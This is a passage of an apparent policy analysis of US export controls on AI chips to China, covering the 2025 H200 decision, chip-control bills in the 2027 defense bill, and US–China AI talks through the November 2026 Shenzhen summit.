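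The reporters relied on current and former officials, who had some reason to take credit for stopping an unpopular sale. But Lutnick and Greer's opposition makes the account more believable, because neither man opposed chip sales in general and Lutnick had defended the H20 decision in July. They may also have seen little need for another concession, since the administration was already preparing others in return for Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets.

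Congress had less opportunity to affect the decision. On the day of the meeting, the House Select Committee on the CCP announced that Moolenaar was introducing a House version of the GAIN AI Act with Krishnamoorthi. On November 6, Cotton and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a resolution on American AI dominance. By then Trump had told CBS that he would not let China buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025).

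The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 490* (2025) praised the administration's AI plan and its efforts to keep advanced chips from China. It did not mention Blackwell or criticize Trump, which probably made it easier for Cotton and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, to support. The resolution was nonbinding and endorsed a position Trump had already taken, so it could at most make a later reversal more awkward.

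Congress still had some indirect influence. The Senate's October 9 vote had shown Trump's advisers that chip sales were unpopular in both parties. Rubio had been a leading China hawk in the Senate until he joined the administration in January 2025. But he had Trump's attention before the meeting because he was secretary of state, and the reported arguments were about national security, not votes in Congress.

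These advisers were probably more important because the usual policy process was weak, so a decision could depend on who spoke to Trump last. The Wire China (2025) reported in September that the administration had gutted the National Security Council, which used to coordinate export controls. Some officials said this left technology policy toward China to the president's whims.

### How the GAIN AI Act dropped out of the defense bill

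The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act even after Trump had ruled out Blackwell sales. In September, David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to remove it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). In November, White House officials asked members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025).

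The House had passed its defense bill without the GAIN AI Act on September 10, seven weeks before Moolenaar introduced his version of the act. So negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep a provision that only the Senate had approved. On December 3, Huang visited Washington and spoke to reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office. Within days, the provision had been dropped from the bill, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

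That article treats the result as a victory for Nvidia's lobbying. Nvidia lobbied hard, but Amazon and Microsoft were on the other side, so corporate pressure alone does not explain the outcome. White House opposition probably mattered more, because Republican leaders in Congress rarely challenged Trump. Attaching the measure to the defense bill did not protect it, because congressional negotiators removed it before the bill reached Trump, and no member had to cast a separate vote against it.

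On December 4, Coons and Pete Ricketts led a group of senators in introducing the SAFE Chips Act, which would write the existing limits on chip sales to China into law (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act*, 2025). Trump relaxed those limits four days later.

### The H200 approval

On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. News reports attributed the decision partly to Huawei's progress. White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable system built from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They also considered estimates that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

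Moolenaar disputed this in a December 12 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He said the Huawei system matched Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips. The 910C also depended on foreign parts, including processors that a Huawei shell company had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. Moolenaar doubted that China could make the chip in large numbers without that supply. He asked for a briefing by January 15, 2026, but also praised Trump's earlier controls and promised to support his AI plans.

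The letter did not reverse the approval, but Commerce adopted part of the thinking behind the GAIN AI Act when it issued the H200 rule in January. Sellers had to certify that exports would not leave American buyers short of chips or manufacturing capacity, and China could receive no more than half the volume the seller supplied in the United States. These conditions were probably the most hawks got out of the 2025 fight, although the administration could change them without asking Congress. Brian Mast responded with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review such licenses.

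The available accounts of the October decision against the Blackwell sale point more directly to Trump's advisers than to Congress. Members of Congress opposed both the Blackwell and H200 sales, but only the Blackwell sale failed, which suggests that their opposition was not decisive. Hawks could argue that they made the Blackwell sale politically impossible and so pushed Trump toward the older H200, which may be partly true.

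### Whether chip sales help or harm the American lead

Supporters of sales want to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Programmers usually write AI software for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to Huawei chips takes time and money. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has less reason to switch. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack," according to Fortune (2025). Bessent feared that Huawei would otherwise spread its standard in the developing world.

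Nvidia also had a lot of money at stake. The Wire China noted that Huang called China a $50 billion market. Supporters of selling chips to China argue that Nvidia can spend some of the profit on better chips, and that every sale lost to Huawei helps pay for a competitor.

The hawks answer that computing power is America's main advantage over China, which has plenty of engineers, data and electricity. The Coons–Cotton resolution put American production of AI computing power at 43 to 120 times China's, a wide range because it depends on both the number and the quality of chips. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee from the hawkish think tank FDD, cited an estimate that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

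The testimony also rejected the idea that China would become addicted to American chips. It quoted Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that China imported technology in order "to catch up better." Beijing had recently set aside nearly $70 billion in subsidies for its chip industry, which suggests it did not intend to rely on Nvidia for long. Moolenaar took a softer line, and his August plan assumed limited sales could prolong Chinese dependence.

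Much of the dispute depends on how many good chips Huawei can make. If Huawei already sells every chip its factories can make, an H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power and takes little business from Huawei. If Huawei has chips it cannot sell, Nvidia's sales would take some of its customers and slow its growth. The reports of shortages in late 2025 favor the hawks. Their position would weaken as Chinese production grew, and Chan later testified that the controls had encouraged China to build its own supply chain.

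The administration's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If Huawei can nearly match Nvidia, Chinese companies have an alternative and are harder to keep dependent on Nvidia. If it cannot, H200s give China chips it could not get at home, which is what the hawks fear.

### What the H200 licenses produced

Sales have been too small to settle the argument. In July 2026, two months after Commerce granted the licenses, its head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, said deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received about 10,000 chips each by late August, although the US had approved up to 100,000 for each, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).

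China accounted for under 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in second-quarter data center revenue, or less than $890 million, which put the government's cut at about $220 million at most. The shipments to China also reduced Nvidia's overall profit margin, and the company left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast.

Two likely reasons for the small number of orders are Beijing's preference for domestic chips and the age of the H200. The H200 was two generations behind by August 2026, when Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Chinese companies that wanted something better could rent Blackwell chips abroad, as ByteDance was reportedly doing in Malaysia.

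On November 17, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang stepped down, said Nvidia would no longer ship the licensed chips to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The company could easily afford to stop. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that its quarterly data center revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier to $107.6 billion.

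## Chip controls in the 2027 defense bill

In December 2025, congressional negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defense bill. A year later, hawks are close to attaching three broader measures to the fiscal 2027 bill. Together, the measures would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to object to other advanced chip sales, make companies track their chips abroad, and press allies to restrict chipmaking machines.

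Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on December 3, 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of December 5, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

### Which chips a president could still offer

The AI OVERWATCH Act matters most for diplomacy because it would limit which chips a president can offer China. Brian Mast introduced it in the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. Jim Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30 with Republicans Cotton and Ricketts and Democrats Warren, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada.

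The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), sorts data center chips into two classes. A chip is "covered" if it scores at least 4,800 on total processing performance, the measure used in the GAIN AI Act, or if its memory moves at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. A covered chip becomes "restricted" at a score of 21,000. A chip with a lower score can also fall into either class if its performance per unit of area is high enough. Commerce could license a covered chip for China after notifying Congress, but would have to refuse every license for a restricted one.

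| Chip | Approximate score | What Commerce would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Just under 2,400 | Notify Congress, because of the chip's fast memory |
| H200 | 15,800 | Notify Congress |
| B200 (Blackwell) | More than 31,000 | Refuse the license |
| Any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 | 4,800 or more | Refuse the license |

According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), the rule on new chips would stop Nvidia from designing another product to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20. The rule would also make the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X the best American chips a president could offer Beijing while the ban lasts. Both were already aging in 2026, so they would be worth less as a concession each year. A Chinese company could not avoid the rules by buying through a foreign subsidiary, because the rules also apply to any buyer whose ultimate parent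 is headquartered in China.

For each covered sale, Commerce would send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a copy of the application and the proposed license at least 30 days before approving it. Commerce would have to certify that:

1. the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations;
2. the sale will not leave Americans short of chips or of parts such as high-bandwidth memory;
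3. the sale will not reduce the US lead over China in installed computing power;
4. the sale will not harm national security.

It would also have to hand over the analysis behind each certification, and the director of national intelligence could add a separate assessment. Under the House version, Congress could then block the license by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days, according to FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the think tank FDD.

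When senators added the chip bill to their defense bill in July, they shortened its ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Banks's office reposted. If Trump signed the defense bill in December 2026 and the ban began at once, it could end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office.

The April text would also have canceled existing licenses for covered chips and frozen new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The July summary in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the strategy but does not mention the cancellation or the freeze.

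### Chip tracking, chipmaking machines and rented computing

The Chip Security Act, sponsored in the Senate by Cotton, is meant to expose smuggling. It would require a location-tracking mechanism on advanced chips and make exporters tell the government if they learn that someone has diverted or tampered with one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 on March 26, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding similar language to the House defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have Commerce first study which mechanisms could reliably verify a chip's location, and would make it require one within a year. According to Faisal, the version now headed for the final bill would also accept inventory monitoring.

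One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in Singapore could send a coded message to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia's Johor state, just across the strait. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. It could not be in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometers from Singapore. The test does not identify who is using the chip, so it would not catch a Chinese company renting computing power in Johor.

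The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill on chipmaking equipment led by Ricketts, would mainly affect ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to match American controls on sales to China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own licensing rules to their companies, which it can do because the machines contain American parts or technology. If the act were signed into law in December 2026 and the 150 days began immediately, the deadline would fall in May 2027.

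Negotiators softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a complete ban on servicing would gradually disable many of those already in China. The negotiated version would instead require ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines there. The change helps ASML, but it also lets the president grant that permission as part of a deal with Beijing.

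The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. It was one of four chip bills that lawmakers were promoting in November, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), but it is not among the three that Scott approved. The AI OVERWATCH Act now includes language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick. According to Banks's summary, Commerce would have to certify that a chip sale will not help unauthorized parties gain remote access. That condition applies to chip sales, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would regulate renting itself. How far Congress restricts remote access will depend on the final wording.

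### From committee votes to a stalled defense bill

Opponents began campaigning against the AI OVERWATCH Act before the House committee voted on it in January. Within two days, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar criticisms, some of them presenting Mast's bill as a Democratic effort. Two posts had the same typo, a lowercase "l" in place of the "I" in "AI." Khawam recounts that the publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had organized undisclosed paid campaigns before. Model Republic did not identify who paid for this one, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it. Mast blamed Huang, accusing him and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies.

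The campaign did not stop the committee. By July 14, all three bills were in the manager's amendment to the Senate defense bill, a package of changes that senators would adopt together. But that day, Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because they opposed its cost and Trump's war in Iran.

The House passed its own defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war. Republicans had arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules but lacked the support to pass the Senate. Lee (2026) noted in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Trump was refusing to sign any other legislation until Congress sent him the voting bill. Disputes unrelated to China were therefore holding up the chip measures.

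In August, the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to House Republican leaders, urging them to keep the three bills in the final package. Trump's own side was split over chips, since the White House opposed the bills, according to Semafor, which first reported the letter.

Industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders on September 3 asking them to leave the chip-tracking bill out of the defense bill. Three weeks later, during Xi's visit to Washington, Senate Democrats called for votes on the chip measures, even though their own party was helping to hold up the defense bill that contained them. Roll Call reported that the defense bill would have to wait until after the November elections.

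### The Nvidia scandal and Scott's approval

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days after he resigned. Trump had vouched for him, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

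The scandal made chip controls much more urgent for Republican leaders. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" on the issue. A Senate aide told Reuters that Republicans were eager to add new restrictions to the defense bill.

Scott announced his position shortly before Huang testified to his committee on December 3. It was the first time he had signaled support for the bills, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval mattered because congressional leaders usually get a committee chair's consent before putting that committee's subjects in another committee's bill.

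At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks complained that Huang now said he supported his bill, though Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it the year before. Banks also accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings. The headline of his PBS News interview, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026), summarizes his view.

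The measures had support before the scandal. House committees had approved them by large margins, and senators had put them in the defense bill four months earlier. But the GAIN AI Act had gotten even further, passing the full Senate in October 2025, and Republican leaders still let negotiators remove it. The difference in November seems to have been that siding with Nvidia had become embarrassing.

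### What Trump could do

The White House has opposed the measures for most of the year. In January David Sacks endorsed a social media post that described the AI OVERWATCH Act as an attack on presidential authority. As of mid-July the administration had not taken a public position on the three bills, but Semafor reported in August that it opposed them. In November Bessent called new legislation unnecessary. None of this is a promise to veto the defense bill.

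Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the defense bill with almost anything in it, because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. That is probably right, though Trump's 2020 veto shows that he might refuse. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips.

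Banks has tried to make the bill easier for Trump to accept. His office says the bill "affirms" the president's own policy against selling the most advanced chips to China, and writes into law the conditions Commerce attached to H200 sales in January. That claim is partly true. Trump did rule out Blackwell sales in 2025, but he could reverse that policy on his own. Under the bill, he would need Congress to change the law.

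The White House could also try to get the measures removed before leaders publish the text, as it did with the GAIN AI Act. That would be harder now that the Speaker and Scott support chip controls, but it would spare Trump a public fight over a veto.

Timing may also help Trump. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. This Congress ends on January 3, so if the bill reaches him after about December 22, he could block it by leaving it unsigned, and Congress could not override him. The new Congress would have to start again, but Trump might not gain much, since the Democrats who take over both chambers could write a stricter bill.

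### What Commerce did without Congress

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, headed by Jeffrey Kessler, issued its own chip rules on June 2 and November 16, 2026. The November rules, issued three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, targeted remote access.

The evidence that Congress prompted the November rules is circumstantial. In the week before Commerce issued them, lawmakers publicly promoted four chip bills, including one on remote access. Members were also criticizing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for his oversight of Nvidia's exports and for the administration's refusal to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies. Two people told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. This pressure gave the department good reason to show it could act. Bessent's statement fits this explanation, because new rules made it easier to argue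 that Congress did not need to pass a law.

But the administration also had its own reasons to act. The scandal involved a company suspected of getting restricted chips to China, so weak enforcement became a problem for the president as well as for Congress. Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia computing power abroad before Washington tightened the rules, and any delay would have let them sign more contracts. Congress most likely affected the timing of the rules, but the scandal would have forced some response anyway. Neither the scandal nor the defense bill explains the June rules, which came five months before the scandal and six weeks before senators added the bills to the defense bill.

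Unlike a law, the November rules can be withdrawn by Commerce, so a president can offer to relax them in return for something from Beijing. This is the main reason hawks still want a statute.

### A promised chip sale, day by day

Suppose Trump signs the defense bill in December 2026, and it includes the House's joint resolution and the AI OVERWATCH Act largely as Banks introduced it. Suppose he then promises Xi at a summit on April 5, 2027, that a Chinese cloud company can buy 100,000 H200s, and officials take 30 days to review the application.

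| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 5 | The president makes the promise. |
| April 6 | Nvidia applies for a license. If the final law keeps the freeze and Congress did not get the AI strategy by March 23, Commerce must refuse the application within one business day. |
| April 6 to May 6 | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review the application, and Commerce prepares its certifications. |
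| May 6 | The two committees receive the application and the proposed license, which starts the 30-day clock. |
| About May 24 | This is the last day Congress can send the president a resolution and be sure of any time to override his veto before the clock runs out. |
| June 5 | Commerce can issue the license, unless Congress has enacted the resolution. |

If the president had promised B200s instead, Commerce would have to refuse Nvidia's license application. The bill gives the president no emergency waiver, so he would have to persuade Congress to change the law or wait until the ban expired.

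The H200 sale could also fail during the review in April. If the buyer were Tencent, Commerce would have to certify that Tencent does not support the Chinese military, although the Defense Department lists it as a Chinese military company. Nvidia's forecast of tight supply would make it harder to certify that Americans will not face a shortage. The certification on computing power would be easier, because 100,000 H200s would barely reduce the American lead.

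Congress would probably not block the license, because the president could veto its resolution. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under a similar process that Congress set up in the 1970s, and none of them stopped a sale.

The 30-day wait would still weaken the president's promise. Under current law, Commerce can license a sale as soon as it finishes its own review. Under the bill, Xi could not count on the chips for at least another month, and he could hold back his side of the bargain until then. The wait would be 60 days if Congress were notified between July 10 and September 7.

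The president could avoid the delay by sending the papers to Congress on March 6, so that the license would be ready on the day of the summit. But then members of Congress would learn, a month before the summit, what he planned to offer. If the news leaked, Beijing could treat the H200s as already won and ask for something else.

For arms sales, the executive branch handles this problem through private consultation. The State Department usually shows a proposed sale to the committees 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice, and it generally waits if a committee leader objects. This lets officials drop a sale quietly, without embarrassing the foreign buyer. Khawam doubts that the same practice would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with it. Even with arms sales, the Trump administration ignored a committee leader's objection in February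 2025 and went ahead with $8 billion in sales to Israel.

### Objections from industry, allies and Beijing

Industry's main complaint about the tracking bill is that foreign customers will trust American chips less if they think Washington controls them. The concern is real. In 2025, China cited the tracking proposal when it accused the H20 of possibly containing backdoors. But Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track processors for US government audits. It is hard to argue that tracking will drive customers away when the largest chip seller is requiring it. Nvidia could fairly answer that it can change its own software much faster than Congress can amend a law.

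Anthropic is an exception to the industry campaign, according to Axios reporting cited by Roll Call. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." AI developers also have a commercial interest in restricting these sales, because Chinese companies with fewer chips are weaker competitors.

Others object to using the defense bill for chip controls. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wanted lawmakers to pass the bill without the controls, which he thought would harm the industry. Attaching them does let members avoid a separate vote on a major change in trade policy. But Congress has passed much of its AI legislation this way, and committees had considered the chip-control bills for months.

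The constitutional objection from Sacks and others, that the AI OVERWATCH Act intrudes on the president's control of foreign policy, is weaker because Congress delegated the power to license exports to the executive branch. In the defense bill for fiscal 1999, Congress reversed an executive branch decision to loosen export controls, returning commercial satellites to the list of controlled weapons after technology had leaked to China.

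Khawam has a better criticism of the ban on the most advanced chips. He argues that inertia can keep a ban in place after the reasons for it have gone, and would prefer to let Congress review those sales as well. The 18-month limit partly addresses this concern. Hawks can also point out that review has never stopped an arms sale, so without a ban Congress probably could not stop a Blackwell sale that the president wanted.

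Allied governments object most to the MATCH Act. The Dutch government has opposed it on behalf of ASML, which expects to earn about 20 percent of its revenue in China this year. Under the bill, the United States would regulate allies' companies if their governments refused to cooperate, which could make those governments less willing to help with other controls. Supporters can answer that years of persuasion left large gaps, since China was still the main buyer of one important type of ASML machine in 2024. The softer rule on servicing reduces the cost to ASML, but the company would need permission from American officials.

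Beijing said earlier in 2026 that these and similar measures would damage world trade and disrupt chip supply chains. It has also disrupted the chip trade, by telling Chinese companies not to buy H20s in 2025 and then to pause their H200 orders. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If he is right, a ban on Blackwell sales would rule out the chips Beijing wanted, and Chinese companies might buy more H200s. The greater risk for Washington is retaliation. If China cut off rare earths, the metals at issue in the 2025 H20 deal, the new law would prevent the president from offering Blackwell chips to restore the supply.

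## US–China AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments discussed AI in five rounds of talks, two under Joe Biden and three under Trump. None ended with an announced easing of chip controls. The most concrete result is the incident channel, a direct line on which each government is supposed to warn the other of serious AI incidents. Other results are vaguer, and Washington has announced some of them without public confirmation from Beijing.

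### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North American department, led the Chinese delegation.

The Americans wanted to hear how Chinese officials thought about the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules and protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. US officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls, so they had little to offer except an account of their own approach to safety. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date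 for another round.

Six days before the Geneva meeting, a bipartisan group in Congress that included Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill to let the Commerce Department restrict exports of AI models as well as chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 3 eight days after the meeting, but it never became law. The bill gave Chinese officials reason to expect more restrictions whatever they said in Geneva, although it was not a response to the talks.

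### The statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024

Earlier that May, a State Department official had publicly asked China and Russia to match a promise by the United States, Britain and France that humans would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China did so on November 16, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and both affirmed the need to keep human control over that decision. Both governments published the commitment.

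The United States gave up nothing in the statement, because its policy already required a human decision. Neither government gained a way to inspect the other's command system. The statement also doesn't address the risk that the human making the final decision could be relying on warning software that wrongly reports an attack.

Members of both parties in Congress had already introduced a bill in April 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, and the defense bill enacted in December 2024 made a similar principle US policy. Congress can therefore support a limit on American AI if it prohibits something the armed forces do not want to do anyway. Three days after the Lima meeting, the Commission published its recommendation to race China to AGI.

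### Beijing, May 2026

The US and China held no official AI dialogue in Trump's first year back in office. When Trump met Xi in Busan in October 2025, he dropped the idea of raising Blackwell chips. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks that agreement among the summit's most important results.

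The April memo on distillation had threatened to strain relations before the visit, according to Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026). Moolenaar had warned Trump against selling China the best American technology.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides did not discuss chip controls in Beijing. His account does not rule out conversations about sales that existing rules already allowed. Jensen Huang attended the summit, and the Commerce Department granted licenses for H200 sales the same month. But the only known US offer on AI was another meeting.

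### New York and Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the talks that followed, according to a July Reuters report that cited five unnamed sources (Quartz, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. Asia Times (2026) connects this confidence to the AI partnerships China made with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference that month.

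On September 20, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. All four deal mainly with economic policy, whereas security officials and diplomats had led the Geneva delegations. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that the Americans had also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

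Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Stanciuc describes as the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges as constructive.

At his meeting with Trump in Washington, Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House said in a fact sheet that the countries had set up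 a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create a channel for incidents.

Beijing confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them in terms very close to the American ones. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. In practice the two names seem to mean the same thing. The difference would matter if officials later tried to write rules for superintelligence in the usual sense, because they would first have to agree on which systems they meant.

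The administration also limited the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The best-known criticism from Congress that week was about chips. Before Xi arrived, Moolenaar had warned against concessions, and Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away export controls. If Greer's account is right, Schumer's accusation better fits Trump's approval of H200 sales the previous December than anything US negotiators offered in New York.

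### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use their next meeting to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Six days later, Commerce issued its rules on remote access. The Commission published its annual report on November 18. Trump and Xi met the next day, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. On November 20, two House committees published their report criticizing American companies that use Chinese models.

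After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gotten into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish article based on Reuters. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation to control the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). "Minimum guardrails" could therefore mean anything from a promise of further talks to a shared list of tests.

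On November 20, Bessent announced a more specific result, telling CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

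Those two sentences describe different commitments. If an officer ordered a drone attack and software then picked each target, the operation would satisfy the second sentence because a human launched it. It would probably break the first, because the software made military decisions without a human. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," so the second, narrower commitment might not change American practice. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

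The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control." He presented this as something they should do, and the account does not mention military AI. Both governments have confirmed the two results from September, but for the later ones there is only the American word:

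| Subject | What the United States has announced | What China has announced |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it to happen | Absent from its accounts of Washington and Shenzhen |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump said both leaders favored them, without a definition | Absent from its account of Shenzhen |
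| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent said both leaders agreed | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

China's silence doesn't prove that Bessent misreported the meeting. Official Chinese summaries are short, and Xi may have agreed in conversation to a principle that his officials did not want to publish. But an American diplomat who accused China of breaking the military understanding would have no Chinese text to cite. The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower but more useful here, because both governments published it.

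Trump did not loosen chip controls in Shenzhen. Bessent said he had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license. As of December 5, the two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What is unsettled about the incident channel

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some observers have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up that line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Both knew what it was for, because a missile launch is easy to recognize as an emergency. An AI incident might be harder to recognize, since it might begin as a few odd entries in a company's server logs.

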